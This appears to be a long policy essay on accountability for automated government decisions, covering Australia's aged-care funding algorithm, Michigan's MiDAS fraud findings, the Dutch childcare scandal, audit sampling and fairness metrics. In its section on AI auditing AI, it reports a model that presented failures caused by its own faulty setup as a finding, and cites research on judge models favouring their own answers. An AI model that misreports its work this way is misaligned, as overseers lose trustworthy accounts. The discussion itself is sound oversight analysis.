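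The safeguards for automated decisions in British data protection law do not apply once an official is meaningfully involved, however strongly the software influences that official. General administrative law still applies to these decisions. Zerilli, in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, argues that relying uncritically on an algorithm can amount to fettering discretion, just as blindly following departmental policy can.

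Decision-makers must also ask themselves the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information they need to answer it. Lord Diplock described this duty in a dispute about schools. In 1976 a newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, decided to keep its selective grammar schools, which the previous council had agreed to replace. The new council had little time to select pupils, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary considered the decision unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out the old plan, but he had not established whether it could manage a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

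Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that this duty to inquire should extend to software. If an AI tool materially influences a decision, the public body should look into the tool's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case, and should inquire further the more it relies on the tool. The housing office, for example, should ask how often a proposed refusal is wrong. If it has officials sign 60,000 refusals without knowing that 15% are mistaken, it has not informed itself about something central to each one.

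The duty is weak, though. In a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that how far to inquire is mainly the authority's decision. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the information it had. Paul Craig, a scholar of administrative law, doubts that this standard is enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because the more an authority relies on AI, the more important information about the AI's reliability becomes to a rational decision. On either view, an agency that had never measured its tool's errors would struggle to defend a decision based on that tool.

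### How Australia removed the override

In 2021, an Australian royal commission recommended a single assessment process for aged care, which led to the Integrated Assessment Tool. A trained assessor asks an older person about health, mobility and daily life, using up to 11 clinical tests and questionnaires as needed, and enters the answers into the tool. One algorithm then assigns a level of funding for help at home, and another sets the person's priority for Support at Home, the main programme.

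The funding algorithm considers what the person can do, how well existing help meets their needs, and "compounding factors" that make their situation more complicated. *Aged care single assessment system*, a report by the federal auditor (ANAO), describes the algorithm as rules-based. But according to an internal email that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law, the algorithm uses regression equations to account for the compounding factors, and the published rules do not contain those equations.

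The department collected 22,002 assessments in a 2023 trial and hired the consultants Taylor Fry to review the data. They advised that it was prudent to run a classification system for a period without letting it determine funding. Their review did not cover whether the system would be good enough to remove the human decision-maker. They understood that the department would test the model substantially first, and that the results would influence how much final responsibility a person kept.

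Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early guidance had promised assessors that they could override the tool's result. On 31 October 2025, the day before the new Aged Care Act took effect, the department planned to phone assessment organisations to tell them otherwise. Assessors could still depart from the result to recommend residential care or short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care, but they could no longer move someone from one level of ongoing home support to another.

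The software kept its override function, including the prompt for a reason, but the department enforced the restriction through its instructions. It planned to monitor how often assessors used the function and to raise improper use with their employers as part of contract management. The department promised a "supportive and educational approach" while everyone adjusted, but an assessor who thought a result was dangerously wrong now had reason to worry that overriding it could affect her employer's contract.

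The department gave a legal reason. Section 78 of the Act requires officials to classify people according to criteria, methods or procedures in the rules made under it. The department reads section 81-10 of those rules as prescribing the criteria so closely that nobody may approve a level different from the algorithm's. It withheld the legal advice behind this reading when it released the papers.

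Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, objected that section 81-10 does not mention overriding at all. Scarr sat on the committee that examined the rules and said nobody had suggested to it that guidelines would prevent assessors from overruling a result. His objection does not defeat the department's argument, since a rule can leave no room for a different answer without forbidding one. The missing regression equations are a bigger problem, because an official who had only the rules could not work out the level that the rules supposedly dictate. In any case, the government could have changed the rules. The Act lets the rules prescribe procedures as well as criteria, and a procedure could include an override.

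### The case for consistency

The department also had a policy reason that deserves weight: people with similar needs should receive similar funding. Assessors differ, and a person's support at home should not depend on which one visits. An assessor visiting someone at home also has strong reasons to raise a level and few to lower one. Because the budget is limited, a generous override for one person can mean a longer wait for another.

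Overrides also take time. ANAO reported that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days. If assessors had to write detailed reasons for every override, the queue might grow.

But a formula applied the same way to everyone can be consistently wrong. Each of the 11 clinical tools has an error rate, and an article in Aged Care Insite warns that these errors compound. For example, if each tool independently misjudged 3% of people, 28% of those who took all 11 would get at least one wrong result. Many such errors would not change the funding level, and most people do not need every test. More seriously, the article says that no studies show how well integrated assessments predict the services people need or what happens to them. Without that evidence, the department could not show that its tool assessed people correctly, even if it could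 show that similar people got similar results.

For example, motor neurone disease can disable people within months, but the tool repeatedly failed to account for this urgency. On 3 June 2026 the government announced a priority pathway for people with the disease. People with other fast-moving conditions still have to wait for the government to notice the same problem in their cases.

Requests for review rose steeply. There were 170 in the whole of 2024–25, under the old system, and 989 between November 2025 and early June 2026, Liao reports. The department had finalised 606 of them. It affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, while applicants withdrew 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing. (These outcomes account for only 541 of the 606.)

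The department therefore changed 59% of the 224 decisions that it either affirmed or altered. People who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a wrong result, so this percentage is not an estimate of the tool's error rate. It also may not measure faults in the algorithm. If reviewers can only enter new answers into the same tool, as Chaney described, a review can correct an assessor's entries but not the formula.

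The government later added an escalation pathway for complex cases in which the funding does not seem to match the person's needs. Assessors can change the information that goes into the tool, but the algorithm still determines the funding. An assessor who knows which answer would produce a higher level may be tempted to enter it even if it is wrong, much as Colorado's caseworkers entered fictitious data to get around faulty rules. Letting assessors override the result openly, with a written reason, would produce more accurate records.

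### The attempts to restore it

Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on aged care, introduced a bill to let qualified assessors change the algorithm's result if they judged it clinically wrong. Decision notices would have to explain how the tool was used, and anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who believed the result was wrong could ask for a reassessment. The Greens and the independent senator David Pocock were among the bill's sponsors, and the Senate passed it on 2 July 2026, according to The Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). Aged Care Insite (2026) reports that the governing Labor Party then moved to shut down debate and the bill stalled.

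The Greens say the algorithm consistently underestimates people's needs. That may be right, but nobody had published a test that could confirm it. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reports that in April the Commonwealth Ombudsman was examining complaints about the tool but not directly investigating the algorithm, a distinction critics found absurd.

EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises the Ombudsman's report of 26 October 2026, which found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. The Ombudsman agreed with the department that current law gives assessors no authority to replace the algorithm's decisions. It recommended changing the law so that the officials who make the final decision can substitute their own when a result is clinically inappropriate or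 against the older person's best interests. The department "noted" this recommendation without committing to it, and pointed to its narrower escalation process.

The report also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission. One was to explain automated decisions and open their rules to scrutiny, and the other was to have a body monitor and audit them. The report said the tool would remain a "technological black box" unless the department became more open. A year earlier, a department official had written that independent experts could examine the algorithm because "it is not a black box model". Both descriptions can be accurate, because only officials in the department could read the equations. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman could not yet tell whether outside experts could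 use it to reproduce a result.

The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or how often people received a wrong one. The department cited its 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it had used to adjust the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. This probably explains why Liao reports that the algorithm was never trialled before its introduction, despite the 22,002 assessments. The trial gathered data for building a classification system rather than testing the finished one.

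*Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee's interim report in November also called for an immediate change in the law. The committee found that flawed scoring delayed care and pushed people into hospitals and residential homes too early. Yesil points out that an override would not repair the scoring. An assessor can correct the result for one person, but the next assessor will get the same wrong result for a similar person and has to notice it too.

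The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. How much it helps will depend on details the government has not yet settled publicly. If reviewers can decide the funding level themselves, people will be able to request a real override. If reviewers can only correct the answers and run the tool again, the new route will add little to the existing reviews. It also matters whether assessors can start a review, because a frail person who has just received an official letter is badly placed to judge whether the formula's result reflects her condition.

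The choice between this narrow route and the general override in the Senate's bill depends on how often the tool is wrong and how well assessors can tell its wrong results from its right ones, and nobody has those figures. If the tool is wrong in 2% of cases, a general override would reduce errors only if assessors were about 50 times more likely to overrule a wrong result than a right one. If it is wrong in 20%, about four times would be enough. An independent review of the tool, due to report in the first half of 2027, could measure both. Panels of experienced assessors would decide a random sample of cases without seeing the algorithm's answer, and a second panel would settle the disagreements. The review could then compare the results that ordinary assessors would have overruled with those the panels found to be wrong.

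## Monitoring and auditing the system

An override corrects one decision, and only after someone suspects an error. An agency that wants to know how often its system errs, and against whom, has to look for the errors itself or rely on other people to report them. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) calls the first kind of oversight a police patrol and the second a fire alarm.

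### Police patrols and fire alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz described two ways the US Congress supervises agencies. In patrols, legislators inspect a selection of an agency's work whether or not anyone has complained. With fire alarms, they set up procedures for citizens and interest groups to complain, and step in when someone does. They argued that Congress sensibly preferred alarms, and was not neglecting oversight, as critics thought, because it patrolled so little. In their view, patrols use up time on conduct that nobody objects to and still miss many violations, while alarms require little effort from legislators and alert them to problems their voters care about.

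Complaints and appeals can reveal a system's errors only if people notice that something has gone wrong. White House memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), acknowledges that people affected by a decision may not know how far AI influenced it, and that software may take no action without notifying anyone. A household that is never offered a supplement has no letter to appeal against, and one that is refused may assume that the computer applied the law correctly.

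Complaints also give a distorted picture of who is harmed. Suppose the housing-benefit office serves two equally large groups, and fewer people in the second read the official language well. Its system wrongly refuses 100 households in the first group and 200 in the second. If 30% of the wrongly refused households in the first group complain and 5% in the second, the office receives 30 complaints from the first and 10 from the second. It will also receive almost no complaints about wrongful grants.

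An office still needs a way for households to complain, because they notice problems that no auditor thought to look for. Several complaints about the same rule are a good reason to inspect it, but the office cannot work out its error rate from complaints.

### Re-deciding a random sample

Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, described a split between scholars who equated delegation with abdication and others who assumed that oversight was enough to prevent it. For a single benefit system, an agency can measure how much goes wrong. A patrol at the invented office could work like this:

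1. Each month, an auditor draws cases at random from all decisions, including grants and refusals that nobody contested. The office must not be able to repeat the draw until it likes the result.
2. A clerk removes the system's outcome, score and letter from each file.
3. Two experienced officials decide the case separately, and a panel settles any disagreement before it learns what the system decided.
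4. The auditor compares the answers with the system's and counts wrongful refusals and wrongful grants separately, for each group of applicants.
5. The auditor uses the same method every month, so that a change in the figures reflects a change in the decisions.

Officials who read the same file as the system can be misled by the same outdated register entry, so they should check the facts of some cases by telephoning the household.

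The number of files depends on how precise the estimate has to be. To estimate an error rate *p* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, the auditor needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

files. For an error rate of 5% and a margin of one percentage point, that is 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01², or about 1,825. At 80 minutes a file, two officials per case would need about 4,900 hours a year, which is roughly three full-time posts. An office with two million applications would need hardly any more files than this one.

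A sample of this size is too small to measure error rates well for small groups. If refugees make up 2% of applicants, only about 37 of the 1,825 files will be theirs. The margin of error for them is about seven percentage points either way, and even if the system gets 5% of their cases wrong, there is a 15% chance that none of those 37 files contains an error. Such groups need their own samples. The hypothetical office has 4,000 refugee applicants a year. Because that population is small, checking about 410 of their files would be enough to measure a 5% error rate to within two points. Getting to within one point would take about 1,250.

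Rare errors are also hard to estimate from the main sample. The system wrongly grants 1,000 applications a year, but the sample would contain only about nine of them, so the estimate for the year could easily fall anywhere between 350 and 1,650. An office that needs a more precise estimate should sample additional grants.

Two yearly samples of 1,825 files cannot reliably show that the error rate has risen from 5% to 6%, because chance alone often produces differences of up to about 1.5 points. A large, sudden fault is easier to detect. With 152 files a month, the auditor should expect seven or eight errors. If the office investigates whenever there are 15 or more, it will do so needlessly in about one month in a hundred. If the error rate doubles, the office will notice within three months about nine times in ten.

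Simple counts can reveal some faults within a day. The system makes 800 decisions each working day and refuses about 240 applications, so more than 280 refusals in a day would be very unusual unless the mix of applicants had changed. These counts take almost no effort, but they can't reveal a rule that was wrong from the start, such as Robodebt's averaging, because they show only changes and such a rule produces steady figures.

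### When fairness measures conflict

Once an auditor has error rates for each group, someone has to decide which rates should be equal across groups. In an invented example with two groups, the system's accuracy for eligible people is the same in both groups, and so is its accuracy for ineligible people, but a larger share of group A is ineligible.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
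| Ineligible applicants | 400 | 200 |
| Eligible applicants refused | 60 of 600 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Ineligible applicants refused | 380 of 400 (95%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Refusals that are wrong | 60 of 440 (14%) | 80 of 270 (30%) |

Eligible people in both groups are equally likely to be wrongly refused, but a refusal letter sent to someone in group B is more than twice as likely to be wrong. The office could make the letters equally reliable by cutting group B's wrongful refusals from 80 to 30. Then 30 of the group's 220 refusals would be wrong, which is 14%, the same as in group A. But the office would then refuse 10% of eligible people in group A and less than 4% in group B.

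The conflict follows from the arithmetic. If a system refuses a share *f* of eligible people and a share *t* of ineligible people, and a share *q* of the group is ineligible, then the share of refusals that are wrong is *f*(1 − *q*) / (*f*(1 − *q*) + *tq*). If two groups have the same *f* and *t*, both above zero, but different *q*, the share of refusals that are wrong must also differ between them.

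COMPAS, an American score for reoffending risk, set off a public dispute about fairness in 2016. The news organisation ProPublica showed that among defendants who did not reoffend, the score had labelled Black people high-risk about twice as often as white people. The maker replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims were correct, and researchers then proved that when groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can have equally reliable labels for each group and also equal rates of false positives and false negatives.

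More data cannot settle which measure matters most. Equal rates of wrongful refusal protect eligible applicants, while equally reliable refusal letters matter to a tribunal deciding how much to trust a refusal. Discrimination law may rule out some measures. The legislature, or the elected council if the system belongs to a city, should choose among the rest, because the choice determines who bears the errors. A supplier would have reason to pick a measure its product passes, and an auditor who picked one would be making policy and then auditing compliance with it. The auditor should report all the measures, preferably as numbers of households, so that a councillor who knows no statistics can still judge whether 80 wrongful refusals in group B are acceptable.

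### What official auditors have found

In *Understanding algorithms* (2021), the Netherlands Court of Audit examined algorithms in central government and concluded that they were not black boxes, because its auditors could analyse them. It also called for continuous monitoring. The accompanying audit framework covers responsibility for the algorithm, the model and its data, privacy, and the security of the surrounding IT. It also addresses ethical questions in each of these areas.

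The court then applied the framework to nine algorithms at nine organisations, choosing them mainly for their effect on people and their risk. Three met all the basic requirements, according to *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). The police had not checked for bias in a system that forecasts where and when incidents are likely. The office responsible for identity data could not verify for itself that its outsourced algorithm for assessing passport photographs worked properly, which could lead to discrimination. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

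One of the nine handles housing benefit. It pays automatically if an application meets all the conditions and otherwise passes the case to an official. This is similar to the invented office's rule that the system may grant but not refuse. The auditors criticised weak security in the surrounding IT, which could let someone corrupt the data without authorisation.

The court deliberately chose risky systems, so its results do not mean that two-thirds of Dutch government algorithms would fail. An organisation could also meet requirements of this kind without knowing what share of its decisions are wrong, so an audit of controls should be combined with deciding a sample of cases again.

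The minister responsible promised to tackle the shortcomings with the organisations and report to parliament, but problems continued elsewhere. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority warned that agencies still widely used "ill-considered" algorithms that discriminated against citizens (Dutch News, *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data*, 2024). In February 2026 justice ministry inspectors examined the probation service, which had used faulty algorithms to assess whether prisoners were likely to reoffend (Dutch News, *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks*, 2026).

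The Court of Audit's survey, *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), covered 70 organisations that were using or had used 433 AI systems. For more than half of the systems, the organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks. The auditors also saw that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk.

Auditors elsewhere have found similar weaknesses. In February 2025, Australia's federal auditor rated the tax office's arrangements for governing AI as only partly effective. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's October 2026 report on the aged-care tool looked more closely at how one system treats people.

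### Choosing an outside overseer

An overseer needs to see the system, be free to criticise it, understand it and get something done about it. Powers differ by country, but the usual pattern is this:

| Overseer | Access | Independence | Expertise | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit office | Broad, including files and IT systems | High; reports to parliament | Strong on controls, weaker on individual entitlement | Can demand evidence but not order a change |
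| Ombudsman | Files relevant to an investigation | High | Strong on fair treatment, often weak on statistics | Can demand evidence, then recommend |
| Data protection authority | Systems that process personal data | High | Strong on data, weaker on benefit law | Can order an agency to stop; may fine it |
| Legislature | Ministers, and documents it demands | Low if the governing party has a majority | Few technical staff | Can change the law or the budget |

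No overseer has all the powers it needs. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, for example, could not force Australia's health department to accept its main recommendation on aged care. A data protection authority can stop unlawful processing of personal data, but it has no general mandate to correct a misreading of housing law.

Oversight is hardest at the local level. *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024) points out that local and regional authorities use most of the Dutch public sector's AI systems, while the councils, auditors, ombudsmen and journalists who should oversee them have limited capacity and expertise. Council members doubted they knew enough about AI. A shared national team of auditors would help more than a small specialist post in every town.

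For the invented office, the audit office is the best choice to draw the sample of cases and hire the officials who decide them again. Parliament should pay for this from the audit office's budget, so that the director cannot cancel an unwelcome audit. The benefit statute can make up for the auditor's lack of power by requiring the director to answer each finding publicly within, say, 60 days. It can also set an error rate above which the system must stop granting or refusing applications until parliament's committee has heard from the director.

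### How complete the public registers are

Outside overseers need to know that a system exists before they can audit it. Britain asks public bodies to describe their algorithmic tools in a standard format, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, and publishes the records in a public register. The scheme was voluntary until 2024, when it became mandatory for central government. The register then grew from six records to 59 in 12 months, according to the UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* later counted 136 records from 73 public bodies.

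The duty clearly increased publication, but without a count of all the tools in use, nobody can calculate what share of British tools the 136 records represent. In February 2026 the minister Ian Murray was still describing a phased rollout (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). Elena Hess-Rheingans, the official responsible for getting departments to adopt the standard, explains in Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story* that agreement in a meeting does not mean teams will submit their records immediately.

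In October 2024, the Dutch national Algorithm Register listed only 5% of the 433 AI systems in the Court of Audit's survey, or about 22. Omissions matter less for the 167 systems that were still experimental. But even if all 22 registered systems were past that stage, they would be only about 8% of the other 266.

An auditor can estimate how complete a register is by compiling a second list from other sources, such as contracts and invoices. If the register includes 20 of the 50 systems on that list, it is perhaps 40% complete. Systems that agencies built themselves leave fewer invoices, so the true share could be lower. A stricter rule would forbid an agency to use a system in decisions until it has published its record of that system.

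### American rules for high-impact AI

The US federal government relies mainly on agencies to check their own systems. Memorandum M-25-21, which replaced a Biden-era memorandum in April 2025, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects, even if an official makes the final decision. AI used to determine whether someone gets or keeps a federal benefit, or to detect benefit fraud, counts as high-impact unless an official explains in writing why it does not.

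The agency must test such a system and assess its impact before using it. Afterwards it must monitor the system, train the people who operate it, provide human oversight, offer affected people a timely human review or appeal where appropriate, and let users and the public comment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or unacceptably hinder critical operations, but the agency must normally publish a summary of the waiver. Small, short pilots are exempt under certain conditions.

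Like the EU's AI Act, the memorandum excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it would not cover a federal system that used Robodebt's averaging. Vought also says that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a household that was refused could not enforce it in court.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices for each high-impact system or stop using it. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required information for its 90 high-impact uses in operation and had withdrawn four others. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its own inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services were among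 those that had published no update.

The Department of Energy reclassified both of its high-impact uses as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified one. These changes may be correct, since Energy's two uses were Microsoft Copilot tools. But agencies can avoid the requirements by changing a label, which gives them the same incentive that worried the Dutch auditors. An outside body should check a sample of the systems that agencies have labelled not high-impact.

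### Whether AI can audit AI

An official takes 80 minutes to re-decide a case. A language model could read the file much faster, so an office might have AI check all 200,000 decisions instead of a sample. This is useful only if the model judges the decisions well, and research from 2026 gives several reasons for caution.

Models used as judges may favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote them. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models placed that same answer. Because the comparison is between rankings of the same answer, better answers alone could not explain the gap. All eight models showed the bias, and revealing which model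 wrote each answer reduced it only slightly. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different model families.

Results from other tests are more mixed. Of the 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight favoured their own output, nine marked it down and three showed almost no bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) suggests that part of the bias reflects uncertainty, since a model that cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one may choose its own wrong answer. Controlling for this removed nearly all the measured self-preference on a set of mathematics problems, but a clear preference remained on a broad multiple-choice test.

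The remedy depends on why a judge model misses an error. If the model favours its own style, an office can use a judge from another company. If the model cannot solve the case itself, a different judge of the same ability will miss the error too.

Models can also misjudge their own results. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress, gave leading models some of their own work tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low in an experiment on other models, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An AI auditor could likewise mistake a fault in its own test for a fault in the benefit system. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch tasks and found that none met the standard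 for employees, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Even an imperfect AI auditor can help find errors. Suppose one checks all 200,000 of the invented office's decisions and flags 70% of the 10,000 wrong ones and 4% of the 190,000 correct ones. It would flag 7,000 + 7,600 = 14,600 decisions. Officials who read the flagged files would find errors in almost half of them, compared with one in twenty if they picked files at random.

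The auditor flagged 14,600 decisions, or 7.3%, which overstates the true error rate of 5%. The office can correct for this if it knows the share of errors the auditor flags (*d*) and the share of correct decisions the auditor flags (*f*). The true rate is (flag rate − *f*) / (*d* − *f*), which here is (0.073 − 0.04) / (0.70 − 0.04) = 0.05.

But *d* can change without anyone noticing. If the office replaces its benefit software with a model that makes the same mistakes as the auditor, the auditor might flag only 20% of the errors. It would then flag 9,600 decisions, and an office still using the old value of *d* would calculate an error rate of 1.2%, three-quarters lower than before, even though errors were just as common. Officials therefore have to keep re-deciding the random sample themselves, and the office has to recalculate *d* and *f* from their answers whenever it changes either the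 system or the auditor.

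## Correcting wrong decisions

An office can use a random sample to estimate how many households it has wrongly refused, but it identifies only those in the sample. To find the others, it has to let people appeal or search for the mistakes itself. Michigan and the Netherlands both relied on appeals for years and began searching only after a lawsuit or a scandal.

### How one household gets a decision changed

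People who have moved or fallen ill often miss a first letter. The hypothetical housing-benefit office should therefore try again by telephone or another channel before it treats silence as an answer, and it should never treat silence as an admission of fraud.

The burden of proof should depend on who has the evidence and who wants to change something. The office can reasonably ask a new applicant for a tenancy agreement. When the office stops a benefit or claims money back, it should have to prove that something was wrong. Robodebt instead made recipients disprove the debts it claimed they owed. An accusation of fraud also requires evidence that the person knew the information was false, and a mismatch between two databases is not enough.

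The office then has to decide whether to keep paying during an appeal. Suppose 1,000 households appeal against losing €180 a month, the appeals take three months, and 400 succeed. If payments continue, €324,000 goes to the 600 households that lose. If payments stop, the 400 that win go without €216,000 while they wait. Continuing is the better policy if withholding a euro from an eligible household does more than 1.5 times as much harm as paying one to an ineligible household. For tenants close to eviction it almost certainly does, and the office may recover some of the €324,000 later. (These figures are invented.)

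The reviewer has to be able to remake the decision. Reviewers in Australian aged care apparently cannot do this if they can only correct the answers and rerun the tool. At the housing office, an official who took no part in the refusal should hear the household, consider facts the program has no field for, and set the award. A tribunal outside the office needs the same power. Judicial review alone is a poor substitute because a court that finds a refusal unlawful usually sends the case back to the office to decide again.

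### Michigan's automated fraud findings

People in Michigan had a right to appeal when the state accused them of unemployment fraud, but some learned of the accusation too late to appeal. In October 2013 the state's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a $52 million computer system that compared claimants' statements with employers' records. MiDAS spread some people's quarterly wages evenly across the weeks of the quarter, much as Robodebt later spread annual wages across fortnights, and so flagged discrepancies that did not exist.

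When the figures conflicted, the system sent the person a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information and gave them ten days to reply. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended. If the person didn't reply, the system issued a finding of fraud.

The agency could then demand the benefits back, plus interest and a penalty of up to four times their amount. Someone accused of wrongly receiving $3,000 could owe $15,000 before interest. The state collected the money from wages and tax refunds. According to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024), tens of thousands of people faced automatic accusations, and the state later acknowledged that it had failed to have a person double-check them.

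After a federal lawsuit, the agency reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. The system had made about 40,000 of these findings alone, and 85% of them were wrong. Officials had taken some part in roughly 22,600 others, and 44% of those were wrong. The officials may have prevented some errors, but the two groups of cases may also have differed from the start. By August 2017, the state had refunded about $21 million.

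Refunds could not make up for bankruptcies or lost homes, so victims had also sued the state for damages in 2015. The state fought the claim until the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the victims could receive damages. The state then agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the suit began.

The settlement covered only some of the victims. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, puts the class at approximately 3,000 people, although the system had made about 34,000 wrong findings on its own. According to Michigan Public (2022), people qualified only if the state had first taken their money after a cut-off date. Those who qualified had to submit a registration form and then a claim form by deadlines in April 2023 (Michigan Attorney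 General, *Bauserman Unemployment Insurance Agency False Fraud Class Action Deadline Nears*, 2023). Victims who missed a form could lose their compensation, even though the state had caused the harm by treating people who didn't reply as guilty.

### Why appeals leave most errors in place

Even a fair and generous appeals process corrects only the cases that people bring to it. The invented office's system wrongly refuses 9,000 households a year. If one in ten of those households appeals and 80% of the appeals succeed, the office corrects 720 refusals, and the other 8,280 stand.

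The success rate of appeals does not show how many decisions are wrong either, because it depends on how many correctly refused people appeal and on what the reviewer is allowed to do. The office correctly refuses 51,000 applications a year. In each row of this table, 15% of refusals are wrong, and reviewers never reverse a correct refusal.

| Wrongly refused who appeal | Correctly refused who appeal | Reviewer's power | Appeals | Corrected | Success rate |
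|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | Remakes the decision | 1,920 | 720 | 38% |
| 10% | 4% | Remakes the decision | 2,940 | 720 | 24% |
| 10% | 2% | Reruns the tool | 1,920 | 45 | 2% |

The last row assumes that rerunning the tool corrects only one wrongful refusal in twenty. A minister could cite the resulting 2% success rate as proof that the system is excellent, when the reviewers had no way to find most of its errors.

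People who appeal also differ from those who don't. For *The Appeal of Internal Review* (2003), Dave Cowan and Simon Halliday interviewed people whom British councils had refused help with homelessness. Some did not know they could ask for a review, some doubted that the council would judge itself fairly, and others had no energy left for another procedure. Some thought officials had merely applied fixed rules, so a challenge seemed pointless. A letter explaining that a computer calculated the result could easily strengthen that belief.

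Chatbots can draft an appeal in minutes, which may be changing who appeals. Boughey (2026) writes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that large language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies.

AI may be increasing the number of legal challenges to government decisions in England and Wales. *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* (Guy and Tomlinson, 2026) reports that people filed 2,630 judicial review claims there in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the year's total would be 44% higher than the 3,647 claims of 2025. The judge in charge of the Administrative Court suspects that people without lawyers are using AI to help them file claims. Guy and Tomlinson are more cautious, because judicial review caseloads rise and fall for many reasons. They expect AI to have a greater effect on complaints systems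 that are cheap to use and closer to everyday decisions. A housing office's appeals desk is one such system.

Suppose that, because of chatbots, 30% of the households the invented office wrongly refused now appeal, as do 10% of those it correctly refused. The office would receive 7,800 appeals instead of 1,920. It would correct three times as many errors with about four times as much work, but 6,840 wrongful refusals would still stand.

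### Correcting a shared fault

If a single misread rule caused 6,000 of the 9,000 refusals, appeals alone would correct about 480 of those 6,000. The office can correct many more if one successful appeal prompts it to search for the other refusals caused by the same error.

The office first has to stop applying the faulty rule and suspend any debts that depend on it. It then uses its decision records to find and recalculate the affected cases. Where the necessary data are missing, the office should accept the household's account unless it has evidence to the contrary, because keeping the records was the office's job. It also has to send the corrected results to any other agency that used the wrong ones.

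Households should receive the arrears without applying. If the 6,000 refusals fell evenly over a year and the average award is €180 a month, each household has missed about six months by the end of the year, and the office owes €6.5 million. (These figures are invented too.)

Compensation is harder, because the office's data do not show who borrowed money or lost a home after the refusal. The office has to ask people about those losses, and should do so in the letter that announces the arrears. People outside the office can tell when it has finished only if it publishes how many households it has found, paid and failed to reach.

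### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state missed an early chance to correct a fault shared by many childcare allowance decisions. Under a 2005 law, parents received the allowance in advance and had to pay part of the cost of childcare themselves. The tax administration paid nearly everyone who applied and checked afterwards. If parents could not prove the hours of care or their own contribution, the administration often demanded the whole year's allowance back, even if they had acted in good faith. A year's allowance could be around €30,000, and the demands could go back five years.

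A Dutch parliamentary committee investigated the childcare benefits scandal in the Tweede Kamer's *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020). The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, draws on that report in its *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) to explain what went wrong.

The Dutch tax administration used a risk model, trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications, to select suspicious ones. Citizenship was one of the model's many indicators, and the system singled out applicants of foreign origin for detailed checks. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the system had breached the GDPR and relied on discriminatory data about citizenship.

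Officials also targeted parents without using the model. In 2013 the government came under pressure to fight fraud after the discovery that a criminal ring had been claiming other allowances. A new team investigated one childminding agency and unlawfully stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents who used it. The team assumed that 80% of recipients were "bad" and 20% "good", but it eventually found no fraud.

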